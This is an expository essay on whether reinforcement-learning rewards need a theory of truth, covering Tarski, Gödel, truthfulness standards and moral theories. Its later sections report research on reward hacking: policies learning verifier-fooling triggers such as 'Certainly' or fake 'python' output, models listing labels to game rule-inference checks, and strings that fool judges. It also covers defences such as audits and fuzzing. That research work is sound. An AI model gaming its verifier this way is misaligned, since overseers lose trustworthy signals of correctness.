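The ulcer example rests on the assumption that one answer was correct in 1980, whatever doctors believed. The correctness function c requires the same assumption for every question. A critic could object that nobody has explained what makes a response correct. If training is supposed to maximise the average of c, and c depends on truth, the objective may seem undefined until someone defines truth.

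This objection mixes up whether c(x, y) has a value with whether anyone can compute it.

### Values that nobody can compute

Suppose a prompt asks whether Julius Caesar had type O blood, and the policy answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7 and "no" with a probability of 0.3. If he did, the policy's expected correctness is

E[c(x, y)] = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

and if he did not, it is 0.3. There are no remains to test, so perhaps nobody will ever know which figure is right, but one of them is. The expected value of c is well defined as long as c has a value for every response the policy might give.

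Training needs more than this. The optimiser has to estimate the gradient

∇E[c(x, y)] = E[c(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

from sampled responses, so something has to supply c for each of them. Where nothing can, the designer has to use the verifier's score R, whose expected value is also well defined. In Caesar's case, the designer lacks evidence about his blood, and a definition of truth would not provide any.

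For some kinds of mathematical question, no program can compute c in every case. One example is whether an equation built only from whole numbers, variables, addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions, since x and y can each be 1 or −1, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Every such equation either has a solution or does not, so c always has a value. But Yuri Matiyasevich, completing the work of three other mathematicians, showed in 1970 that no general method can decide which (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A designer could still train a policy on these equations, because a program can check a proposed solution by substituting the numbers, and a proof checker can check a proof that no solution exists.

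A training loop can use the word "correct" without a definition. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask an evaluator model questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use its probability of a positive verdict as the reward. They report accuracy comparable to training with labels. The evaluator presumably learned from its training text how people use the word. Its verdicts may still differ from c. The experiments with judges showed how far a policy can exploit such differences, but a more careful definition of "correct" would not have prevented that.

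### What theories of truth would add

According to the correspondence theory, one of several philosophical accounts of truth, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. For example, the belief that ice floats is true because ice floats. If a designer added this theory to a training loop, the reward would be 1 when things are as the response describes them. Most designers already want this, but the theory gives no method for finding the facts, so the verifier still needs an answer key, a measurement or a source.

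The coherence theory would make more difference to training. It holds that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, and *Truth* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this is an account of what truth is, not merely a test for it. Researchers who reward a model's agreement with itself treat coherence as evidence of truth. If the coherence theory were right, coherence would be truth, and a reward that measured it perfectly would have no specification error. But the designer would have to decide whose beliefs make up the system, and coherent systems can contradict one another. The theory is also hard to accept without some form of idealism, the view that the world is not independent of minds.

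The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce is usually understood to mean that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. A reward based on this would arrive very late, as it would have for the theory that the Earth moves. William James, also a pragmatist, held that truth is what is satisfactory to believe, and that true beliefs will not conflict with later experience. This suggests rewarding predictions that come true, as forecasting researchers already do. Rewarding whatever users find satisfying would misread James. A patient may be pleased to hear that a lump is harmless, but if it is cancer, later experience will conflict with that belief.

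According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism (2021), deflationists think these theories mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to discover. On their view, "It is true that ice floats" adds nothing to "Ice floats". If they are right, there is no general method of checking truth for a designer to find, and one has to check each claim by studying what it is about, such as ice or a treaty.

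Whether c has a value can depend on the theory of truth. A correspondence theorist would say that one answer about Caesar's blood is true even if nobody can discover which. A follower of Peirce may doubt this if no inquiry, however long, could settle the question. But no verifier would have good evidence about such a question, so the dispute makes little difference to what a designer can reward.

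### Truth conditions without a test

The logician Alfred Tarski set a standard that any theory of truth for a language should meet. For every sentence in the language, the theory must imply a statement of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

This gives the sentence's truth condition (what has to be the case for the sentence to be true) but not a way to find out whether that condition holds.

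Tarski also showed how a few rules can cover infinitely many sentences. For example, "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true, and "not A" is true if and only if A is not true. A program given the facts that snow is white and grass is green can use these rules to compute that "Snow is not white or grass is green" is true. It could do the same for a sentence with a thousand parts. But the rules don't determine whether snow is white, so someone has to look at snow and enter the answer.

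### Tarski's and Gödel's theorems

Two theorems about formal systems may seem to show that rewarding truth is impossible. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a program can check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Tarski's undefinability theorem is as follows. Let F be a consistent formal system that contains a sufficient amount of arithmetic, and let ⌜A⌝ be a number that encodes the sentence A. Then the language of F contains no formula Tr(x) such that, for every sentence A of that language, F proves

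Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A,

where the arrow means "if and only if".

The proof uses a result known as the diagonalization lemma. Because numbers can encode sentences, a formula about numbers can also describe sentences. The lemma states that for any formula P(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that F proves D ↔ P(⌜D⌝). Suppose a formula Tr(x) of the required kind existed. Applying the lemma to "not Tr(x)" gives a sentence L such that F proves

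L ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝).

But by assumption, F also proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together, the two equivalences imply that Tr(⌜L⌝) holds if and only if it does not hold, which contradicts the consistency of F. L is a formal relative of the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if a consistent formal system F can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, its language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. The proof is similar but uses provability, which, unlike truth, the language of F can define. The lemma gives a sentence G such that F proves that G holds if and only if F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore prove "not G", so F would be inconsistent. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F cannot disprove G either, but in 1936 J. Barkley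 Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

Gödel's theorem concerns what a particular system can prove, though people often take it to mean that some truths are impossible to prove. A statement that one system cannot prove may be provable in another. For example, Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of numbers, which at first grow enormously, always end at zero. In 1982 two other mathematicians showed that Goodstein's theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A verifier that accepted only proofs in Peano arithmetic would therefore never reward a proof of Goodstein's theorem, but one that allowed stronger axioms could.

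Neither Tarski's theorem nor Gödel's prevents a designer from rewarding true answers one at a time. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for every sentence of its own language, but RLVR does not need one. Lean's kernel can accept a proof that 91 = 7 × 13 without defining truth for all of mathematics, and it can reject any response it cannot confirm. Gödel's theorem shows that no single system can prove every truth of arithmetic, but a policy can learn a great deal from the truths a system does prove. The theorems are even less of an obstacle in medicine or history, where verifiers make mistakes because they lack evidence or misread responses.

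Some mathematical statements may have no truth value. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication so far of whether it is true, false or neither. A designer who rewarded "true" or "false" would be guessing. The designer could instead reward a proof that the axioms leave the hypothesis undecided, since that is a different statement, and it has a definite truth value.

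### Replacing truth with a workable standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, adopt Tarski's schema and leave open further questions about the nature of truth. They ask how a society could hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness when nobody knows everything that is true. They propose penalising negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

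Their example is an AI system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems that sell similar products would describe the hats more accurately. Another method is to have evaluators score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and to train benchmark AI systems to predict these scores. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators' score and the predicted score are below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give a statement 0.1. The statement is negligent if the benchmark systems predict 0.2, but excusable if they predict 0.8, because other AI systems would have made the same mistake.

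Certification bodies would apply the standard by testing AI systems before release, and adjudication bodies would apply it afterwards by investigating complaints about particular statements. The evaluators could be a panel of experts, a prediction market or other AI systems. Evans and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the evaluation as a training objective, which would make the evaluation a verifier.

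A verifier of this kind must not let a system offset a serious lie with many accurate statements, or treat a few half-truths as worse than the lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of a falsehood as

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger a gives more weight to serious falsehoods. If a is 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 have a total severity of 5, compared with 1 for an outright lie. If a is 4, the ten half-truths have a total severity of only 0.63, while the lie still counts as 1. A system could avoid every penalty by saying nothing, so the designer would also have to reward useful answers.

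The standard compares a system's statements with the world rather than with the system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues chose this partly because training could change those beliefs. If a developer rewarded a system both for being honest and for making a false statement that increased sales, the system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the false statement.

For some questions, the evaluators will not know the answer. Economists disagree, for example, about how minimum wages affect employment. Evans and colleagues would penalise a confident claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would allow a system to say that a high minimum wage seems to have little effect in most places and that many people interpret the evidence differently.

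### Learning the standard's mistakes

A policy trained to satisfy such a standard will also learn the standard's mistakes. Evans and colleagues accept that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors. They worry that political interests could take control of it and use it for propaganda or censorship, or that it could make accepted beliefs harder to correct.

In 1980, evaluators would probably have marked the true statement "Bacteria cause many stomach ulcers" as likely to be false. Evans and colleagues propose several safeguards for such cases. A system could state an unpopular view if it expressed suitable uncertainty and noted that most experts disagreed. Evaluators would treat many verdicts as provisional, revisit them, and cancel a penalty if the statement turned out to be true.

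These safeguards would work better for regulating AI systems than for training them. A regulator can refund a fine, but by the time evaluators reverse a verdict, training on it has already changed the policy's parameters, so the developer may have to train the policy again. The rule about uncertainty would also teach the policy to sound confident when it agrees with most experts and doubtful when it disagrees, even if its evidence contradicts them. A policy trained in 1980 might have said that stress causes ulcers and added that bacteria could conceivably play a part, which is still better than never mentioning bacteria.

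The standard also becomes harder to apply when an AI system knows more than its evaluators. If evaluators penalise claims they cannot check, users lose access to some of what the system knows, but if evaluators accept those claims, the system can lie without penalty. Evans and colleagues hope that a system trained to be truthful on questions people can evaluate would remain truthful on others, but they regard this as very uncertain, because the honest and grader-pleasing reporters can give the same answers to the questions people can evaluate.

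The objection is a good reason not to treat any standard as final, but it does not show that training needs a theory of truth. Doctors in 1980 knew what it would mean for bacteria to cause ulcers. They were wrong because of their evidence, and evaluators with the same evidence and a perfect definition of truth would have made the same mistake.

### Whether moral questions have true answers

The critic's objection is stronger in ethics, because philosophers disagree about whether c has values at all. For example, whether one may break a promise to spare a friend's feelings may depend partly on ordinary facts, such as whether the friend will find out. But people who agree on every such fact may still disagree about whether breaking the promise is wrong.

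Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels about them. Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) and David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defend versions of this view. If realists are right, c has a value for the promise question, as it does for Caesar's blood type. But no instrument detects moral facts, so a designer would have to reward something that may accompany them, such as sound arguments or agreement with careful people's judgements. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) makes part of the problem more testable by connecting a person's good with what that person would want for themselves if fully informed. A designer could reward a policy for predicting how people's wishes change once they learn the relevant facts, although no survey can make people fully informed.

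J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people who make moral judgements claim to describe objective values, that there are no such values, and that the judgements are therefore all false. Suppose a designer used this theory to set the rewards, and the policy wrote eight responses to the promise question. If the policy called the act right or wrong in all eight, every response would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing. If it denied in only one response that anything is morally right or wrong, that response would get 1 and an advantage of +2.65. The policy would learn to give this answer to every moral question. Few people would want such a model, and Mackie himself went on to discuss how people should live.

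A. J. Ayer took a different anti-realist view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), arguing that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. If so, c has no value for such responses and its expected value is undefined, so the critic is right about these questions. A more precise definition of truth would not help, because it would still not apply to these sentences. The designer would have to reward something else, such as agreement with the attitudes of a chosen group, just as a story judge follows the taste of chosen readers.

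Simon Blackburn also thinks that moral statements express attitudes, but he argues that people who make them can still call them true. According to deflationism, "It is true that breaking the promise is wrong" means no more than "Breaking the promise is wrong", so anyone who accepts the second can accept the first. On this view, c can have values for moral questions, but the designer has to make moral judgements to assign them.

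Others think the right answer is the one a fair procedure would produce. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. A designer could have a judge simulate this choice and reward the policy for reaching the same result. However, people disagree about what the procedure would produce. Suppose everyone has an income of 10 under one arrangement, while under another, half the people have 30 and half have 4. Rawls's principles favour the first because its worst-off members have more. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had an equal chance of being anyone would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. If income measures well-being, that is the second arrangement, which averages 17. The judge would have to adopt one of these views before it could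 supply a reward.

In Jürgen Habermas's version, a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it in a free and reasoned debate. A designer could give the policy a checkable task by organising real debates and rewarding the policy for predicting their conclusions. But real debates leave people out and favour skilled speakers, so their conclusions may differ from those of the ideal debate Habermas describes.

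### Training on moral arguments

Supporters of any of these views can agree that a moral verdict should not depend on the order of the options. A designer can test this without knowing which verdict is right. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments, and measured this kind of consistency among other things.

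The Google DeepMind researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. They encoded each dilemma for a logic program, which confirmed that, under this encoding, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Gemma-4 4B then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgements for each set of eight, and the arguments it preferred earned more reward. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

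The table compares the model before and after training. The last column shows the untrained model's results when its prompt included four worked examples chosen to encourage the desired behaviour.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
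| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

The first row covers scenarios in which the right choice is unclear. Training made the model more consistent on these, but it still often sided with the narrator when given each side's account of the same conflict. If two people each blame the other and a model tells both that they were right, at least one verdict must be mistaken on any view that allows such verdicts to be true. This test can therefore detect some moral errors without an answer key, and training barely reduced them.

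The reward mostly changed how the model wrote. Of all the features the researchers measured, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the model learned to give firmer verdicts. The judge did show some competence on a separate set of arguments, where it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time when it preferred the same argument whichever came first. But people can argue well for a bad conclusion, and each argument in training had to defend an assigned theory.

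The fable test has clear answers because the lesson a fable is meant to teach is a fact about the story, and readers can identify it. The lower score suggests that the model became slightly worse at reading fables, but a model could recognise every intended lesson and still have poor moral judgement.

### Rewarding considerations instead of conclusions

Many other philosophical questions, such as whether free will is compatible with a world governed by fixed laws, probably have true answers, but people don't agree on what they are. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* approaches such questions by listing seven failures to avoid, including hiding confusion, repeating common wisdom and holding inconsistent beliefs. The researchers found promising measures for six of these. But when they trained models to do better on one measure and tested them on another, performance on the second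 stayed the same or got worse about half the time. A designer therefore cannot assume that training a model to be more consistent will also make it better at noticing its own confusion.

Researchers have also developed a reward that does not depend on the response's conclusion. A program lists the considerations in a human answer, and the policy's reward is the fraction of them that its own response mentions. If a human essay on free will raises eight considerations and the response covers six, the reward is 0.75. The policy loses no reward for adding an idea that the human missed or for reaching the opposite conclusion, so the human answer does not have to be right.

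This reward favours long lists, as does a rubric that rewards completeness. Training on it produced large improvements on other subjects and measures, which the researchers attribute to the model's ability to use much longer reasoning. After reading the responses, they concluded that the model had mainly become better at thinking of considerations and had not obviously become better at judging them.

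## How reliable a verifier has to be

Training can work without a definition of truth, but only if the verifier's verdicts are right often enough. Some training runs have survived many wrong verdicts, while others have collapsed because of one weakness in a judge. The outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause such errors.

### Random errors slow training down

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on its wording, length or subject. Let f be the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − m, and a wrong one earns f. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, is

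J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference helps the policy tell correct responses from wrong ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which gives

(average advantage of correct responses) − (average advantage of wrong responses) = J/σ.

The table applies this to a policy that is right 40% of the time and samples large groups.

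| Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J | Average advantage if correct | Average advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.5 | +0.61 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.2 | −0.24 | +0.16 |

The verifier in the second row makes many mistakes, but the updates still point in the right direction, with half the strength. When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, so the policy drifts without improving. When J is negative, more training makes the policy worse.

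Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how the probability w of a wrong response changes during training. If η is the learning rate,

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

If w starts at 1, it never changes, because a policy that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. Otherwise, any positive J eventually brings w down to zero, so random errors can slow training considerably but don't change the end result. Once few wrong responses remain, doubling the training time cuts them to about a quarter if the verifier accepts every correct response, but only to about half if it rejects some.

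On MATH-500, the rule-based checker has a J of 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90, and the language model has a J of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50. If all their errors were random, a designer could use either one and train for longer with the language model.

### Training with 40% of the rewards reversed

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for wrong answers to those questions and not for correct ones. J therefore averaged 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was right. With half the rewards reversed, J was zero and the model did not learn, as the theory predicts. The gain at 40% is therefore unlikely to be one that a Qwen model would make whatever the reward.

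Other models tolerate fewer errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Real training also has a limited budget, so slower learning can leave the model with a lower final score. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks for two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, it reached 20.8% with no added errors. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. A penalty for drifting from the original model can make the loss permanent, because the policy stops improving once the penalty offsets the weakened reward signal.

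Judges' errors are rarely random, so J can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which judges with an accuracy of at least 92% improved a policy, while judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left it worse than before training. A judge that is right about 81% of correct responses and 81% of wrong ones has a J of 0.62, which should have been more than enough to improve the policy if its errors were random.

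### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the true answer. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
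|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None, after training | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
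| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but 85 points when it accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of ordinary reasoning. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. When the word was "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. The reward reinforced this habit, and the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

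Egashira and colleagues predict which outcome a trigger will cause by calculating its conditional advantage C, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. In the earlier group of eight responses, two of them correct, a phrase that appears in one correct response and one wrong one has a C of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong responses has a C of −0.58. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, rewarding a different three-word phrase each time, and four of the phrases show the pattern.

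| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as closely associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it.

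Reducing a verifier's errors can even lower the policy's final accuracy. When the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, training stalled. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the reward now pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Conversely, a verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, yet Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

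Whether a verifier's errors do harm also depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" error did it no harm. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Egashira and colleagues found the same broad pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they tested only arithmetic, with errors simple enough to describe in one line.

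In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness that nobody had planted. Their tasks ask a model to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right label for each example, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, did this, while GPT-4o and other models without such training did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model took this shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks, and in a training experiment the verifier's reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250. The verifier applied its criterion perfectly, so this was a specification error. A stricter verifier, which also tested answers on equivalent versions of each problem, kept reward and true performance close together.

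Policies do not discover every loophole. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of such results, one in which RLVR is robust to false positives and any hacking comes from the base model, and another in which RLVR amplifies hacking. Both accounts can be right. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, six models first imitated solutions of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Reinforcement learning then made two of them hack heavily within 100 steps, while the other four hacked little or not at all.

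### When accepted errors grow

These experiments show that a rare false positive can spread, but not exactly when. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition for when it will in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so every response is correct, an accepted error or a rejected error, with probabilities P_c, P_e and P_r. The expected reward is P_c + P_e, so a policy with 60% correct responses and 10% accepted errors earns the same as one with 10% correct responses and 60% accepted errors.

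Let q = P_e/(P_c + P_e) be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group, let v be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the group more likely. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, q grows when

(v_e − v_c) · (v_c − v_r) + q‖v_e − v_c‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, correct responses might sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors might sound more confident still. Training the policy to sound confident would then favour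 accepted errors most.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three responses, one of each kind, and can adjust each score separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so accepted errors gain share only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In Moya and colleagues' main simulation, where responses share parameters as they do in a language model, the terms started at −1 and 4q, so the threshold was a quarter. Reward and correctness rose together when q began at 10%, but correctness fell throughout when q began at 50%.

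When q began at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This can happen because the probability of a correct response is the acceptance rate multiplied by 1 − q. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, while q rises from 20% to 40% and then 70%, the policy is right 40%, then 48%, then 28.5% of the time. A designer who checked correctness early in such a run would see an improvement and might stop checking.

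### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues then ask whether a program could use the training record to detect errors that the verifier accepted. The record can contain every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

Suppose a judge in 1980 accepts both "stress" and "bacteria" as the cause of a patient's ulcer. The cause is bacteria in one world and stress in another, but training starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices in both. The policy writes the same first responses, the judge gives them the same rewards, and the optimiser makes the same update. Each later step also starts from identical policies, so the two training runs stay identical however long they continue.

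A program that reads only the record must give the same verdict on "stress" in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. It cannot determine whether there are any errors, because the record would also be the same in a third world where both answers are correct. It also cannot guarantee that an update will reduce errors without reducing correct responses. An update that makes "stress" less likely and "bacteria" more likely achieves this in the first world, but in the second it reduces correct responses and increases errors.

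The argument still applies when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty depends on the policy and not on correctness. The penalty does limit the damage. If the average KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.02, the probability of accepted errors can differ from its original value by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. But the penalty applies to changes towards correct responses as much as to changes towards errors.

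The proof rules out a guarantee of detection that holds whatever the truth may be, but particular attempts can still succeed. Anyone who sees a policy answer every mathematics problem with the same stock phrase can tell that something has gone wrong from their understanding of mathematics, not from the rewards. The agent that detected planted biases in rubric training also relied on its own reading of the responses.

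Some information about correctness, such as labels or a justified assumption about the task, therefore has to come from outside the verifier. More data from the same verifier cannot replace it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that rewards based on a model's agreement with itself eventually collapse, while well-chosen labels for a fifth of the questions kept training stable.

### Correcting the policy with audits

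Moya and colleagues obtain this information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Let g be the gradient of total acceptance, which ordinary training follows, and h the gradient of P_e. Subtracting h from the update makes accepted errors less likely, but may also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of h that lies along g. If h⊥ is what remains, the corrected update follows

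g − λh⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, total acceptance still grows at the rate ‖g‖², while P_e changes at the rate

h · g − λ‖h⊥‖².

If λ is large enough to make this negative, accepted errors decline. Total acceptance is still rising, so correct responses must increase.

A designer can estimate h without auditing every accepted response. If the program audits each one with a one-in-four chance, it counts each error it finds four times. If 12 of 40 accepted responses are wrong, it would audit about 10 of the 40, find about 3 errors, and count them as 12. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when the sample is small.

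To test the method, they trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each digit of a six-digit number with a pair of digits. For instance, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112212 becomes 121221211221. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contains a hint that ends correctly but has errors earlier, so the verifier accepts a copied hint even though it is wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. Each reinforcement learning run then used 320 responses, and the table shows averages over five runs.

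| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

A designer could not use the acceptance rate to choose among the last four policies, although one of them is almost always wrong. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took only about 72 audits per run and did slightly better than auditing half, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Subtracting h without removing the part along g worked just as well in the end, with 96.1% correct when a quarter were audited, but the full method mainly improved correctness sooner.

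The result shows that a few audits can be enough, but the conditions were very favourable. The model was tiny and the task was artificial, with one obvious way to cheat, so correcting each audited error helped to suppress most of the others. The model already gave correct answers 30.5% of the time. Most importantly, the audits were never wrong. If doctors in 1980 had audited the ulcer answers, they would have marked "bacteria" as wrong, and the correction would have removed the right answer more efficiently than ordinary training would.

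Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in their arithmetic experiment, replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was usually enough to prevent a plateau. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it on every second step. The policies usually kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

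Audits can also help the designer decide when to stop. If 1% of accepted responses are wrong, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. However, the policy's responses change during training, so the designer has to keep auditing new ones even after a clean result. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

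### What could serve as an audit

When people know the answer but no program can recognise it, an expert can audit the responses. In a few days, a chemist could check 300 explanations of why ice floats, though a judge scores far more than that during training. The expert should also check the reference answer, which may be out of date. For a formal proof, the expert only has to check whether the theorem expresses the original question.

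Designers can find some weaknesses in these verifiers before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program tries many unusual inputs to expose faults. Fuzzing could reveal, for example, that a verifier accepts any program that prints the expected output, even if the program does not compute it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that fool a judge, then retrained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judge in 8.75% to 31% of cases. Such tests can find an exploitable error with little effort, but they cannot show that none remains.

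When the answer exists but nobody knows it yet, an audit has to produce new evidence. A forecaster can wait for the event, a chemist can synthesise some of the proposed molecules, and a historian can spend a week in an archive checking a claim that a judge accepted in seconds. An audit can be imperfect, but it has to be more reliable than the verifier and must not share its mistakes. A larger language model trained on the same text as the verifier may share them.

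The greater difficulty is that a designer can't choose these audits at random from all the questions. Moya and colleagues' estimate works only if every accepted response has some chance of being audited. Unlike a forecast about next month, a forecast about 2036 has no such chance, and neither does a claim about Julius Caesar's blood type. The designer has to assume that correcting a policy on questions people can settle will also improve it on the rest. The honest and grader-pleasing reporters show how that assumption can fail.

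When people disagree about whether there is a right answer, an audit needs a standard before it can find an error. The designer could ask a panel of readers to compare a sample of stories more carefully than the judge does. This would expose gross failures, such as the policy that refused to write essays. An audit can also check the parts of a response that have right answers, such as whether a moral argument describes the facts correctly.

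The result also depends on the auditors' taste. A panel that prefers plain prose might mark a good lyrical story as an error the verifier accepted, and the correction would then train the policy to avoid lyrical prose. A panel with the opposite taste could train it to avoid plain prose. Auditing more stories would make either panel's preference clearer, but the designer would still have to choose which panel to use.
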